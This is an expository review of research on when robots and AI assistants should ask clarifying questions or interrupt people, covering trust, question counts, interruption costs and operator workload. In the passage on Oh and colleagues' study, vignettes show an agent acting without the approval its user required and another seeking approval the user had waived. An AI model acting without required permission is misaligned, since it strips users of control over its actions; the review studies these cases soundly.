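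In Heron and Lau's (2026) *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, people solved puzzles with a small robot that either offered guidance and encouragement when they seemed to struggle or mostly waited for questions. Among the 24 people whose conversations with the robot worked, trust averaged 67 out of 100 for the robot that offered help and 39 for the one that waited. Adding the five sessions in which speech recognition largely failed reduced the estimated difference to about 7 points, with a margin of error that included zero.

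This study mainly tested encouragement and advice, so it can't show whether requests help or harm trust. It does suggest that how often a robot initiates contact is too crude a measure. Both robots checked in with the user after long silences, and the less trusted one did so more often (21% of exchanges against 13%). The researchers think this was partly because its users talked less, so the check-ins may not have lowered trust. But a robot that says only that it is ready for the next question interrupts people without offering them much.

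### When a wrong guess costs most

People object to some guesses far more than others. In the online study by Lee and colleagues, only 18% of participants thought it inappropriate for the robot to choose a drink. In another story, the user told the robot to walk the dogs. The robot was physically unable to do this, so it opened the back door to let them out, and 65% of participants objected. One participant wrote that the dogs could get lost and reported now being suspicious of the robot.

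The researchers then had 24 people act out similar situations with a real robot and interviewed them about its choices. When safety was at stake, participants wanted the robot to stop and consult them. They also said that a robot that struggled with a door and spilled the groceries should have stopped at the door and called for help. But when the robot put children's toys in the wrong places, they were content that most of the tidying was done.

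Such answers probably overstate how much people want to be asked. Participants already knew that the groceries would end up on the floor, which makes a question look like an obvious precaution. They did not have to answer questions on the many occasions when the robot would have managed the door without help. The same caution applies to *RFM-HRI* (2026), a dataset of reactions to a medical robot that failed while fetching items. Participants suggested clarifying prompts more often than any other spoken response for recovering from a failure, with 74 mentions across 153 failures, but they did so just after something had gone wrong.

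The bets that Violette and colleagues collected give a rough idea of how much trust a question could save. In their experiment, immediate success raised the score by 1.31 and throwing away the stapler lowered it by 0.67, a difference of about 2 points. Suppose a question always leads to success and does not itself lower trust. If the robot's guess would be right 90% of the time, asking gains only 0.2 points on average, which even slight irritation could cancel. If the guess would be right half the time, asking gains about 1 point. If the robot would otherwise freeze and fail, asking gains nearly 4.

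These figures hold only if asking does not itself lower trust, which nobody has established. As of late 2026, no single experiment appears to have compared asking, guessing and failing silently. Still, no existing study shows that a single request lowers trust in a robot that would otherwise have failed, and people's strong reaction to success suggests that a request that rescues the task will usually raise trust. A clarifying question is less useful when the robot could probably have guessed correctly, unless a wrong guess would be dangerous or expensive to correct.

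## How many questions are too many?

A robot will usually benefit from asking one question that saves a task, but its owner may feel differently about the tenth question. *Precision Proactivity* (2025), a study of mental load in AI-assisted work, summarises earlier research as showing that people often prefer a moderate amount of unprompted help to none, but that too much can lower their trust. If so, there should be a point where the amount becomes too much, but as of late 2026, no published experiment seems to have found that point for requests. Researchers have either compared several rates of asking or measured trust, but have not done both in the same study.

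### What a threshold would look like

Suppose researchers have a robot clear the same twenty dishes while asking 0, 2, 4, 8 or 16 questions, and measure users' trust at each count. If trust averages 5.5 out of 7 at the three lowest counts and 4 at the two highest, the threshold lies between four and eight questions. If the researchers tested only 0 and 16 questions, they could not tell a sudden drop from a gradual decline.

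Even if average trust falls steadily as a robot asks more questions, individual owners may still have sharp limits. For example, each owner's trust might stay at 6 until the robot reaches their personal limit, then drop to 4 and stay there. If those limits were spread evenly from one question to ten, average trust would fall by 0.2 with each question, and the graph would show a straight line from 6 to 4 with no sign of the individual limits. To find them, researchers would have to follow the same people through several rates of questioning.

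Researchers also can't easily change the number of questions without changing something else. If the questions are useful, a robot that asks more will do better, and success raises trust. If the researchers script the robot so that the answers make no difference, the extra questions are unnecessary, and people may notice. Adding ambiguous dishes would give the extra questions a purpose, but it would make the task harder. The best available design is probably to vary the number of questions and their usefulness separately, which takes a lot of participants.

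The time period also matters, because eight questions in three minutes are a different burden from eight over an afternoon. Somebody who supervises several robots may run out of time to answer even if they still trust the robots.

### Simon and its teachers

*Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010) came close to the right design for answering this question, with a real robot that asked questions at several rates. In the study, 24 people taught Simon, a humanoid torso with an expressive head and ears that light up, to recognise simple pictures made of two paper shapes. A house, for example, was a pink triangle above a square of any colour. Teachers laid out two shapes and either told Simon whether they made a house or tested Simon by asking whether they did. They continued until they thought Simon had learned the idea or had stopped improving.

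When Simon had a question, it asked the teacher to swap one shape for another so it could learn whether the new picture counted. Each teacher taught Simon in four modes and could ignore its questions.

| Mode | When Simon asked |
|---|---|
| Silent | Never |
| Constant | After every example the teacher labelled |
| Conditional | After an example that taught it nothing new, or once over 80% of the possible examples would teach it nothing new |
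| Invited | Only when the teacher asked whether it had any questions |

Simon learned better in all three questioning modes than in the silent mode, in which only six of the 24 teachers got it to learn exactly the right idea. The researchers found no significant difference in learning among the three questioning modes. People also preferred all three to silence and thought Simon more intelligent when it asked questions. Some said its questions brought up combinations they had forgotten or never considered.

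But constant questions made people feel less in control of the lesson. They rated who had controlled it on a scale from 1 (the teacher completely) to 7 (Simon completely). The constant mode averaged 4.46, close to equal control but significantly further towards Simon than any other mode. Some people complained of being bombarded with questions or of having little left to do. Others liked having less to do, and one found the constant mode "really easy because I didn't have to think".

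Teachers answered a larger share of Simon's questions when it asked constantly than in the other modes, including the one in which they invited the questions themselves. Cakmak and colleagues had expected the opposite, and they suggest two reasons for the result. First, Simon could ask for only one shape to change at a time, so it sometimes needed an intermediate question whose answer it already knew. These questions were more common in the conditional and invited modes, and teachers often spotted them. They made up most of the questions that teachers skipped in the conditional mode. Second, when Simon stayed quiet early on, teachers settled into a plan of their own and may have been reluctant to depart from it.

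At the end, the researchers made people choose between the conditional and invited modes. Of the 24 participants, 16 chose to invite questions and 8 preferred to let Simon decide when to ask, which they found less effort and more balanced. If people had chosen at random, a split at least that uneven would occur about 15% of the time. Each mode also always came with its own picture, so people were choosing between teaching Simon an alien and teaching it an ice cream as well. The researchers noticed that many participants judged how easy a mode was by how intuitive they found the picture.

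The comparison with silence has a similar weakness, because the silent mode always came first. By the time Simon started asking questions, its teachers had already practised, and an experimenter had just told them about its new ability. Judging by their comments, they probably did enjoy the questions, but perhaps less than their ratings suggest.

The experiment did not measure trust. The closest it came was asking people, after each lesson, to estimate how many future pictures Simon would identify correctly. People overestimated Simon when it asked no questions. When it did ask, they underestimated it, though by less, and so kept teaching it after it had nothing left to learn. This would be expected if people treat a question as evidence of ignorance. Here that made their beliefs more accurate overall, because they had overestimated Simon by more when it asked nothing.

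In *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz describe a small pilot where trust did come up in the interviews afterwards. This version of Simon could not speak and asked its questions by pointing, looking and changing the colour of its ears. Of the seven people who saw these gestures, only two understood them as questions. One of the two answered every question, trusted Simon more as the lesson went on, and then became "skeptical" when the questions stopped. The two people who taught a version that asked no questions wished that it would ask some, or that they could ask it what it didn't understand.

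Remarks from so few people prove little, but they raise a possibility that a simple upper limit on questions ignores. Once people are used to a robot that asks when it is unsure, they may not know how to interpret its silence. The robot may have learned the task, or it may no longer detect when it is unsure.

### Seven questions or fourteen

In another experiment, people could decide when they had answered enough questions. Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020) tested a product-search program with Mechanical Turk workers in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*. Each person read an Amazon product's description, which then disappeared from the screen. The program tried to find the product by asking whether particular features were relevant to it, and people answered yes, no or not sure. After every answer, the program showed pictures of the sixteen most likely products.

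For one group of 53 people, the program ignored their answers and used the correct answer every time. For another group of 48, it used the answers they gave, of which about 12% were wrong and almost 10% were "not sure".

| | Correct answers | People's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Median questions per product | 7 | 14 |
| Average questions per product | 11.4 | 21 |
| Stopped because they found the product | 77% | 38% |
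| Stopped because they were tired of answering | 14% | 34% |
| Stopped because the questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |
| Found the program helpful | 84% | 66% |
| Would use such a program again | 61% | 40% |

How long people kept answering seems to have depended on whether the program had found the product, rather than on a fixed limit. The table gives seven questions for one group and fourteen for the group with the less effective program, but a fixed limit should have stopped both groups at about the same number. Even in the group with the lower figure, one person answered 48. About half of that group said afterwards that they would be willing to answer between six and ten questions. This is close to what most of them had just done, so they may have been describing their last search rather than a limit.

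The groups differed in how far each answer narrowed the list of likely products. The program chose questions that would split that list in half. If the answers are reliable, seven such questions can narrow 128 equally likely products down to one.

Information theory gives a rough estimate of how much wrong answers slow this down. If a fraction *e* of yes-or-no answers are wrong, each answer carries at most 1 − *H*(*e*) times as much information as a reliable one, where *H*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*). In the second group, *e* was about 0.135 among definite answers, so *H*(*e*) was about 0.57 and each definite answer carried about 0.43 times as much information as a reliable one. Including the "not sure" answers, and assuming they carry no information, lowers the average to 0.39. On this estimate, people would need about two and a half times as many questions to make the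 same progress.

The estimate assumes that mistakes are random and that the program allows for them as well as possible. In reality, many of the mistakes came from a few badly worded questions. Still, the estimate shows how the search could become much more tiring even though each question was as easy as before. The median time to answer was between four and five seconds in both groups, but the second group gained much less from each answer.

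This explanation fits the results better than a fixed limit does, but the experiment did not test it directly because the researchers did not set the number of questions. People whose searches went badly answered more questions, so the long searches were largely the unsuccessful ones. Some of the fall in willingness to use the program again must be due to its failure to find the product. The percentages are also rough because each group had about fifty people, and workers paid to look for an assigned product may be more patient than shoppers. Zou and colleagues also did not measure trust. A better test would ask everybody fourteen questions and vary how quickly the right product moved up the list.

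People in both groups could see the pictures change after each answer. The owner of a household robot sees no similar change if the robot asks eight questions about where things go before it picks up a plate. The same eight questions would probably be easier to tolerate if the robot put something away after each answer.

### What happens when researchers measure trust

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured trust but compared only two amounts of asking. Its 180 participants used an AI chat assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences, and it answered the others straight away.

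Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. With 90 people in each, the researchers would probably have detected a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, but could easily have missed a smaller one. People who had answered questions were more satisfied (5.3 against 4.9 out of 7) and felt the assistant better understood what mattered to them (5.4 against 4.9). Only 17% of them thought the questions took much effort.

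When the researchers asked these people directly, 81% agreed that the questions had made them trust the final response more. Yet they rated their trust in the assistant no higher than people who had never answered a question did. Perhaps they trusted that particular response more without changing their opinion of the assistant. Or they may have misjudged what affected their trust, which would be a reason to doubt surveys that ask people how questions make them feel.

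People relied more on the responses after answering questions, accepting 60% of them unchanged, compared with 46% when there were no questions. Many of the responses broke one of the user's stated requirements, for instance by recommending a two-week installation when the lock had to be in place within one week. People accepted 52% of these faulty responses after questions and 39% without. This experiment gave no evidence that two relevant questions were too many for anyone's trust, but the questions led people to check the responses too little.

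In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) measured trust repeatedly as requests built up, although their 30 participants only read about the requests. Each participant read records of a simulated week in which a software agent did jobs such as booking study sessions and ordering groceries, and rated their trust in it at Days 2, 4 and 7 as though they were the user. In one record, the user had told the agent to go ahead without asking, but it kept asking for approval. In another, the user had insisted on approving everything, but the agent acted without permission. The agent's work was correct throughout.

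Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points out of 5 when the agent went against the user's wishes after following them, and by a further 0.44 when another lapse came straight after. This looks like the opposite of a threshold, below which unwanted requests would do little harm. But the averages combine needless requests with unauthorised actions, and people whose trust had already fallen had less left to lose.

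Other comparisons by Oh and colleagues suggest that users mind an unnecessary request for approval less than a missing one. Participants chose between an agent that respected the user's wishes but left out a few details and an agent that did complete work but ignored those wishes. When the user had asked to approve everything, 68% chose the agent that asked, despite its incomplete work. When the user had delegated the job, only 15% chose the agent that went ahead without asking, while the other 85% accepted an unnecessary approval prompt to get complete work.

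When the agent went back to respecting the user's wishes, trust rose by 1.27 points on average, less than it had fallen. If the same is true of real requests, designers should be wary of finding the limit by adding questions until users object and then cutting back.

*Does It Affect You?* (2022) describes an experiment with a robot tutor that used several styles of dialogue, from only responding to the learner to intervening uninvited. Trust grew over the session with every style except the most intrusive. The styles differed in how the tutor stepped in, which isn't the same as how often it asked, so the result doesn't establish a threshold for the number of questions. The growth in trust also doesn't compare the same rating before and after, because the starting level came from a questionnaire about people's general tendency to trust.

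### How much should a robot say?

Two experiments from 2026 varied how much information a robot gave people. Neither robot asked for an answer, so the results concern information rather than requests. They are still useful because the experiments tested several amounts, which hardly anyone has done with questions.

Kaushik and Simmons (2026), in *Older Adults' Preferences for Feedback Cadence from an Exercise Coach Robot*, showed videos of a robot commenting on somebody's arm exercises to 100 people aged over 60. At the lowest rate, the robot praised the person's form after four good repetitions in a row and corrected it after three bad ones. At the highest rate, it gave praise after two good repetitions in a row and a correction after one bad one. Viewers found the medium and high rates more helpful than the low rate, and the high rate clearer than the medium rate.

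Ratings did not fall even when the robot talked the most, so if a coach can talk too much, this robot didn't reach that point. It also left about three seconds between remarks. The researchers did not measure trust, and the viewers weren't lifting weights while the robot talked. People in the middle of a difficult repetition might prefer more quiet.

In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) studied 25 people who steered a robot arm with a joystick while the robot guessed which object they wanted and helped them reach it. A screen could draw a box around the robot's best guess or show all its guesses with a confidence score for each. The robot could also speak either version aloud. People used the arm to put groceries on shelves and sort recycling on a cluttered table.

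Only the single box significantly raised trust compared with the same assistance and no feedback, and only in the recycling task (5.52 against 4.56 out of 7). In the shelf task, it raised average trust by nearly as much, from 4.40 to 5.28, but the difference was not significant. These results therefore don't establish that the box works for recycling but not for shelves. It is clearer that extra detail brought no reliable gain in trust in either task.

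People's preferences seemed to depend on the task. For the shelves, 52% liked the full set of guesses best, but for the recycling only 16% did, and 48% preferred the single box. Almost nobody wanted to hear all the guesses read aloud. One participant found this so distracting that they couldn't concentrate. A spoken question is probably also distracting when somebody is busy, because they can't put off listening to it the way they can put off looking at a screen.

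### Why a general number is not defensible

How many questions a particular robot can ask probably depends on how relevant they are, how much progress follows each answer, how much control the user has, and what the user prefers. These experiments don't support a fixed limit such as "no more than three questions per task", which would ignore the fact that people react differently to different questions.

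Relevance has the most varied support. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (Rahmani, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analysed ratings of clarifying questions from Microsoft's Bing search engine. Questions about which aspect of a subject the user wanted generally did better than questions that only asked users to restate what they were looking for. Short and ambiguous searches benefited most. Results for specific wordings were uneven, though, and "What are you trying to do?" received only good ratings in one dataset and none in the other. The general pattern still agrees with the behaviour of Simon's teachers, who were quick to skip questions that could teach the robot nothing.

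Showing progress should also make people more patient, if the explanation of the product searches is right, but it may make them less careful. The chat assistant that Zheng and colleagues tested visibly used people's answers in its recommendations. When a response broke one of their requirements, people accepted it 60% of the time if the assistant had asked about that topic and 43% if it had not. The researchers think people may regard a topic as settled once they have answered a question about it. A robot that makes good use of each answer could therefore ask more questions without annoying its owner, but the owner could also miss more of its mistakes.

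Giving people control seems to make questions more welcome, and the invited mode drew the fewest complaints from Simon's teachers. But some teachers said they forgot to invite questions, which made Simon no better than the silent version. That matters little in a lesson about paper shapes, but a robot holding a metal bowl in front of a microwave can't wait for an invitation. Letting people control when a robot asks therefore makes more sense for questions about preferences than for questions about safety.

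The strongest argument against a fixed number of questions may be that teachers differ. When Simon asked questions constantly, some of its teachers felt bombarded, while others were grateful that they didn't have to think. Cakmak and colleagues recommend that a robot adapt to its teacher. They suggest that experts may do best when they invite questions, while beginners, who tend to choose uninformative examples, need the robot to ask without being invited.

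It is hard to tell when a robot should change how many questions it asks. A rule of asking less when people begin to skip questions could have misjudged when to ask less with Simon, because people answered the largest share of its questions in the mode that some of them found overwhelming.

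## What does an interruption cost when the work is time-critical?

Simon's teachers could take a minute over a question, or ignore it, because the paper shapes stayed where they had left them. In time-critical work, the task continues while a person answers. A plane keeps flying while its pilot reads a message, and an operator checking a rescue robot's photographs falls further behind with each request. After the interruption, the pilot and the operator also need a moment to remember what they were doing.

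### From the alert to the next useful action

Suppose an operator is planning a route for one robot when another calls for help. *Preparing to resume an interrupted task* (Trafton, Altmann and colleagues, 2003) divides what follows into stages. The interruption lag is the short time between noticing the alert and turning to the second robot. The operator then deals with the second robot's problem. The resumption lag runs from the end of that job to the operator's first action back on the route.

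Altmann and Trafton (2004), in *Task Interruption*, measured the resumption lag, the time people take to resume a task after an interruption, with 96 students. The students played a computer game in which they sent tanks with limited fuel and ammunition to attack targets. Ten times in each 20-minute session, the game was replaced by a simulated radar screen, on which they classified objects for 30 to 45 seconds. They then took 3.8 seconds on average to make their first move back in the game, twice the normal 1.9 seconds between actions. A car travelling at 110 kilometres an hour covers nearly 60 metres in the extra 1.9 seconds.

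People stay slow for several actions after an interruption. In a larger experiment with the same game, Altmann and Trafton (2007), in *Timecourse of recovery from task interruption*, recorded 13,377 interruptions of 375 students. The students took about ten actions, or roughly 15 seconds, to return to their usual speed. Their slower actions delayed them by a total of four to five seconds per interruption, on top of the time they spent on the radar screen.

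Altmann and Trafton explain this as people rebuilding a plan from memory, with each part they recall making the next easier to recall. In their model, the time taken by the action in position *p* after the interruption is

RT(*p*) = *F* × exp(1 − (1 + *a* + *a*² + … + *a*ᵖ⁻¹))

where *F* is the time taken by the first action and *a*, a number between 0 and 1, is the strength of the link between neighbouring parts of the plan. The students' results gave values of about 4 seconds for *F* and 0.5 for *a*. With those values, the first four actions take 4.0, 2.4, 1.9 and 1.7 seconds, and later ones level off at about 1.5. The time above that level adds up to 4.3 seconds, of which the first action accounts for only 2.5. A study that recorded only the resumption lag would therefore miss about 40% of the slowdown.

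Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis also found in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* that people took longer to resume a task after longer and more demanding interruptions. An operator should therefore resume work faster after a robot asks "Is it the blue one?" than after it asks for a route across a map, not counting the time spent answering.

A warning before an interruption can take more time than it saves. Trafton and colleagues gave some of their 17 participants eight seconds' notice of each interruption, during which they could look at the game but not play it. All the participants spoke their thoughts aloud, and those with a warning prepared for an average of 13.5 of their 30 interruptions, for instance by telling themselves what to do when they got back. The others prepared for only 3.1. In the first session, the warning saved people about four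 seconds when they resumed, half the length of the warning. By the third session, people without a warning resumed just as quickly. In the 2007 experiment, extending the warning by four seconds saved only about one second. A warning makes more sense if people can keep working until it ends.

Interruptions don't always make people less productive overall. Altmann and Trafton (2004) cite a study of office workers who seemed to make up for lost time by working more efficiently between interruptions, and another in which interruptions improved performance on a simple task. But people can only catch up if the work has some slack, which time-critical work often lacks.

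An average of a few seconds also leaves out the rare cases when people never return to the task. In *Coordinating the Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction*, McFarlane (1999) describes an air traffic controller in Detroit who interrupted a Northwest Airlines crew's pre-flight checklist with new taxiing instructions and a wind warning. The crew did not return to the checklist, took off with the flaps in the wrong position, and crashed. The controller had good reason to call, so the danger lay in the timing and in having nothing to bring the crew back to the checklist.

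### Who chooses the moment

McFarlane identified four methods of deciding when a system may interrupt, and illustrated them with a person supervising a robot driver while talking to a passenger. He then compared the four methods in an experiment with 36 people, who played a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch characters falling from a building. From time to time they had to break off to match coloured shapes, which covered the game while it kept running. Each round lasted four and a half minutes and included 59 falling characters and 80 shapes to match.

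| Method | How the robot driver would interrupt | What happened in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Insists on an answer at once | Promptest matching, but the most matching errors |
| Negotiated | Signals that it needs an answer and lets the person choose when to give it | Most characters saved, but many matches late or never done |
| Mediated | Contacts another device, which decides when to let it through | Neither best nor worst on any measure |
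| Scheduled | Waits for a set time, such as every 15 minutes | Fewest switches between tasks, but fewest characters saved |

People did best at the game when they could choose when to switch to the matching task, but they also put that task off. In a fuller report, *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (2002), McFarlane concludes that this method, negotiation, is the best overall, except when small delays in handling the interruption matter a great deal. In that case, he recommends interrupting immediately.

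McFarlane told participants that the two tasks were equally important, but a robot's request and the activity it interrupts rarely are. A robot that has stopped safely in front of rubble can wait for its operator to finish what they are doing, but a robot driver that needs an answer before the next junction has to interrupt, because a mistake on the road matters more than a broken-off conversation. The best way to interrupt therefore depends on what happens to the robot while it waits, as well as on what the person is doing.

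The mediated method seems the most promising, since in principle it could spare people from managing their own interruptions. McFarlane's version only held the shapes back until there were few characters on the screen, so its middling results don't rule out a better mediator. But software has trouble finding good moments to interrupt. In *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* (2018), a robot interrupted people who were busy with a building task. The median number of interruptions ignored was 0 when a human operator secretly chose the moments, 1 when a software model chose them, and 1.5 when the timing was random. The last two did not differ significantly. The human operators also interrupted less often, about 8 times compared with 10, so people had fewer interruptions to ignore.

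Better timing may make interruptions less annoying without making people trust the system more. Hamid, Li and Liang (2026), in *When2Talk*, gave 41 people rides in a simulated driverless car that told them about events on the road. One version spoke as soon as anything happened. The other spoke at once, waited 20 seconds or said nothing, depending on how important the event was and whether the passenger was watching the road or using a phone. Passengers found the second version more appropriate and much less of an interruption, but they trusted the two equally. The car made announcements rather than requests, and its passengers had no urgent work. Bad timing might reduce trust more among people under more pressure.

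### Impatient advice on a flight simulator

The main evidence comes from an experiment that Parasuraman and Miller published in 2004. Guyton later tried to replicate and extend it in *The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust* (2021). In the original experiment, 16 participants, some of them pilots, used a flight simulator. They steered with a joystick and managed the fuel while an automated adviser monitored the engines. When the adviser detected a possible fault, it told them which readings to check to find the cause. Its advice was correct for either six or eight out of ten faults.

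Parasuraman and Miller also varied the adviser's manners. The patient version gave five seconds' warning, kept quiet if the person was already making the right check, and waited for them to finish before suggesting another. The impatient version gave no warning, told people to do things they were already doing, and urged them to start the next check before they had finished the current one.

People diagnosed more faults correctly and trusted the adviser more when it was patient, and also when its advice was more reliable. Patience seemed to make up for lower reliability, because people with a patient adviser that was right 60% of the time did almost as well as people with an impatient one that was right 80% of the time.

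This is the clearest published sign that the way a system interrupts can lower trust in demanding work, but it comes from only 16 people. Even if all of them tried both versions, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about three-quarters of a standard deviation or larger. Small experiments that reach significance also tend to exaggerate the effect. The claim that patience made up for low reliability is weaker still, because it depends partly on finding no significant difference between two conditions, and an experiment this small could easily miss a real one.

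It is also unclear how much of the harm came from the impatient adviser's bad timing and how much from its additional unnecessary requests, which told people to make checks they were already making. Parasuraman and Miller tried to separate the two with a control group who got only general reminders, such as not to forget the engines while flying. For this group, the timing of the reminders made no significant difference to trust or diagnosis. The researchers concluded that people had objected to being nagged about a job they were already doing, and that they could easily ignore a vaguer interruption.

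That interpretation is reasonable, but the control group had only four people. With a group that small, the study had a good chance of detecting an effect of timing only if the effect was around two standard deviations or larger. The result therefore doesn't show that general reminders are harmless.

Guyton's experiment was much larger, with 204 students in the analysis, but it varied the wording of the feedback messages that students got after each decision rather than their timing. The students worked online, matching taxis to the nearest customers or, in an otherwise similar task, friendly military units to enemy ones. An automated aid suggested matches and was right 60% or 80% of the time. The polite feedback apologised for bad news and encouraged students, while the rude feedback blamed them for mistakes.

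The rude feedback did not make students trust the aid less overall. Average trust, measured by four questions and scored out of 400, was 222 and 225 in the two tasks with polite feedback, and 222 and 224 with rude feedback. Guyton reports that politeness raised trust on one of the four questions, but that question measured self-confidence. It asked students how confident they were that they could manage without the aid, so a higher score could just as well mean that they felt less need of it. The published version, CATLab's *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance* (2024), reports lower self-confidence after rude feedback. Rudeness also raised workload and made people rely on the aid more.

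Guyton's results make it less likely that rudeness in general lowers trust in a machine. They don't contradict the 2004 finding about timing, because the rude remarks in the later experiment didn't interrupt anyone's work. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a close replication with a patient and an impatient adviser. Until somebody does, the 2004 result is a good reason to avoid interrupting people to tell them what they are already doing, but not a reliable estimate of how much this reduces trust.

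### A robot that learns when to call for help

A system can also reduce disruption by making fewer unnecessary requests. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) did this for a robot that explores places such as tunnels and disaster sites, where it may get stuck or keep going over the same ground. When that happens, a remote operator can set a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to walk to before it continues on its own.

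Many robots call for help according to fixed rules. In this study, the rule-based version sent an alert if the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or explored nothing new for 10 seconds. Such rules can't distinguish a robot that is about to free itself from one that is truly stuck, and they don't account for whether the operator could help.

Jiang and colleagues instead trained software to choose, moment by moment, between carrying on and asking. The software uses the robot's recent movements, how much new ground it has covered, the obstacles around it and the time since the last alert to estimate the total future reward from each choice, then picks the choice with the higher estimate. In training, it gained a point whenever the explored area grew and lost one when it didn't, and each request had further consequences.

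| What happened after a request | Reward |
|---|---|
| The operator helped and the robot made progress | Between 6 and 11, depending on how much |
| The operator helped but the robot made no progress | −1 |
| Nobody helped, but the robot made progress anyway | −1 |
| Nobody helped and the robot stayed stuck | +1 |

The last row rewards the software for recognising that the robot needed help, even if none came. The third row penalises unnecessary requests. The software also learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make with help. These predictions don't trigger requests directly, but learning to make them helped the software judge when a request was worthwhile.

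The software learned from records of 134 simulated missions, so training it did not require interrupting real people with thousands of badly timed requests. Software trained this way can overestimate the value of choices that seldom appear in the records, so the researchers used a training method that penalises such overestimates.

These rewards are the same whether the operator is idle or in the middle of something urgent, and a successful request earns at least six times as much as a failed one loses. In McFarlane's terms, the software is a mediator that monitors only the robot. It can filter out requests that wouldn't help, but it can't delay a useful one until the operator is free.

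The software can also earn undeserved points, because it gets its 6 to 11 points whenever the operator helps and the robot makes progress, even if the robot would have freed itself. To see how much this mattered, Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 moments from simulated missions with and without help. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more on average with help, so most of the points were probably deserved.

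They then tested the software with 20 people and a real Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. Each person supervised the robot outdoors for three ten-minute sessions, one without alerts, one with rule-based alerts and one with learned alerts, in random order. Throughout, participants also had to check photographs of objects the robot had detected and accept or reject its labels. They could ignore an alert if they thought the robot didn't need them.

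| Average per session | No alerts | Rule-based alerts | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Time from alert to recovery | – | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The robot explored 14% more ground with learned alerts than with rule-based ones, although it asked for help about a third less often. Multiplying the averages gives a rough idea of why. About 8 of the 17 rule-based alerts led to progress and 9 did not, compared with nearly 7 and 4 for learned alerts. The software had removed more than half of the alerts that achieved nothing, along with about one that would have helped. Some of the failed alerts may have been good requests that the operator missed or answered badly.

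Workload was highest when the robot never asked for anything. Without alerts, people had to keep checking the map in case the robot was stuck. Several said alerts spared them this while they were busy with the photographs. A request therefore has to be weighed against the monitoring it replaces. Learned alerts led to significantly lower workload than either alternative.

Trust did not differ significantly between the three conditions (p = .331). On average, people trusted the robot most when it asked most and least when it never asked, so the averages don't support the idea that more requests reduce trust. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the rule-based alerts led to slightly more trust because they came when the robot had visibly stopped, which is when people expected them. But the differences are small enough to be due to chance and may not need an explanation.

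With 20 people, the study would probably have missed any difference in trust smaller than about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Muir's questionnaire, which it used to measure trust, may not have been very sensitive either. Its questions are mostly about performance, yet trust barely changed when the robot explored 19% more ground than it had without alerts. Perhaps people busy with photographs didn't notice the difference. The study is good evidence that better-chosen requests reduce workload and get more done, but it doesn't settle whether they affect trust.

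### How many robots can one person answer?

These averages also give an estimate of how much of an operator's time one robot takes up. With rule-based alerts, 17 requests at 14 seconds each take 238 seconds, or about 40% of a ten-minute session. With learned alerts, 10.7 requests at 11 seconds each take 118 seconds, or about 20%. Three robots with rule-based alerts would take up 119% of an operator's time, more than one operator can handle, while three with learned alerts would take up 59%. On this estimate, an operator who did nothing else could keep up with two robots with rule-based alerts or five with learned alerts.

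The time from an alert to the robot's recovery only approximates the attention that the alert takes. It is too high an estimate if the operator sets a waypoint in four seconds and goes back to the photographs while the robot is still walking, and too low if the operator then needs time to get back into the other task. If each alert also added the four to five seconds that Altmann and Trafton measured for resuming a task, one robot would take up about 52% of the operator's time with rule-based alerts and 28% with learned ones. Sorting photographs needs less planning than the tank game, though, so resuming it probably takes less time. The difference in recovery time between the two types of alert also fell just short of significance (p = .056), so the evidence is stronger for the fall in the number of alerts.

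Even an operator with time to spare on average will sometimes get two requests at once. If three robots each need the operator 20% of the time, and their problems are unrelated, then when one calls there is a 36% chance (1 − 0.8²) that at least one of the other two already needs attention. If each needs the operator 40% of the time, the chance is 64%. Real requests may overlap more often, because the same patch of difficult ground can stop several robots together. A queue only wastes time for a robot that can wait safely, but some robots can't. An operator's average workload is therefore a poor guide to how many robots they can safely look after.

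Robotaxi companies face the same calculation on a larger scale. At Waymo, staff called fleet response specialists answer when a car is unsure what to do, for example at a blocked junction or in complicated roadworks, according to Future Transport News' *Why every robotaxi needs a backseat driver*. In this kind of remote assistance, a person may confirm whether an object is really an obstacle or suggest a point for the car to drive to, but the car still does the driving. At some other companies, staff steer and brake remotely, which takes their full attention for as long as it lasts.

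Future Transport News does not report how often Waymo's cars call for help, which heavily affects how many cars each specialist can serve. If every car called once an hour and each call took a minute, a specialist who was busy half the time could serve 30 cars. If every car called once every ten minutes, the same specialist could serve only five. Long calls, or calls that arrive together during a storm or a power cut, would need more staff than the average call rate suggests.

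Watching vehicles continuously is more demanding than waiting for them to call. Coventry University reports that one person can efficiently monitor at most about five automated vehicles without being overwhelmed. Operators in its study found clear and timely messages from the vehicles useful, but too many became distracting. These operators only monitored the vehicles and handed any that needed help to a colleague. Someone who also had to solve each vehicle's problem would presumably manage fewer.

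In the same experiment, reported in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) tested what happens when an expected alert doesn't come. Their 24 participants watched videos from three, five, seven or nine vehicles at a time and had to decide which ones were stuck. Each vehicle's display had a message explaining why it had stopped and a timer showing for how long. If the vehicle stood still for ten seconds, the border of its video turned amber. At the end of each session, one vehicle stopped for much longer than that, but its border did not change.

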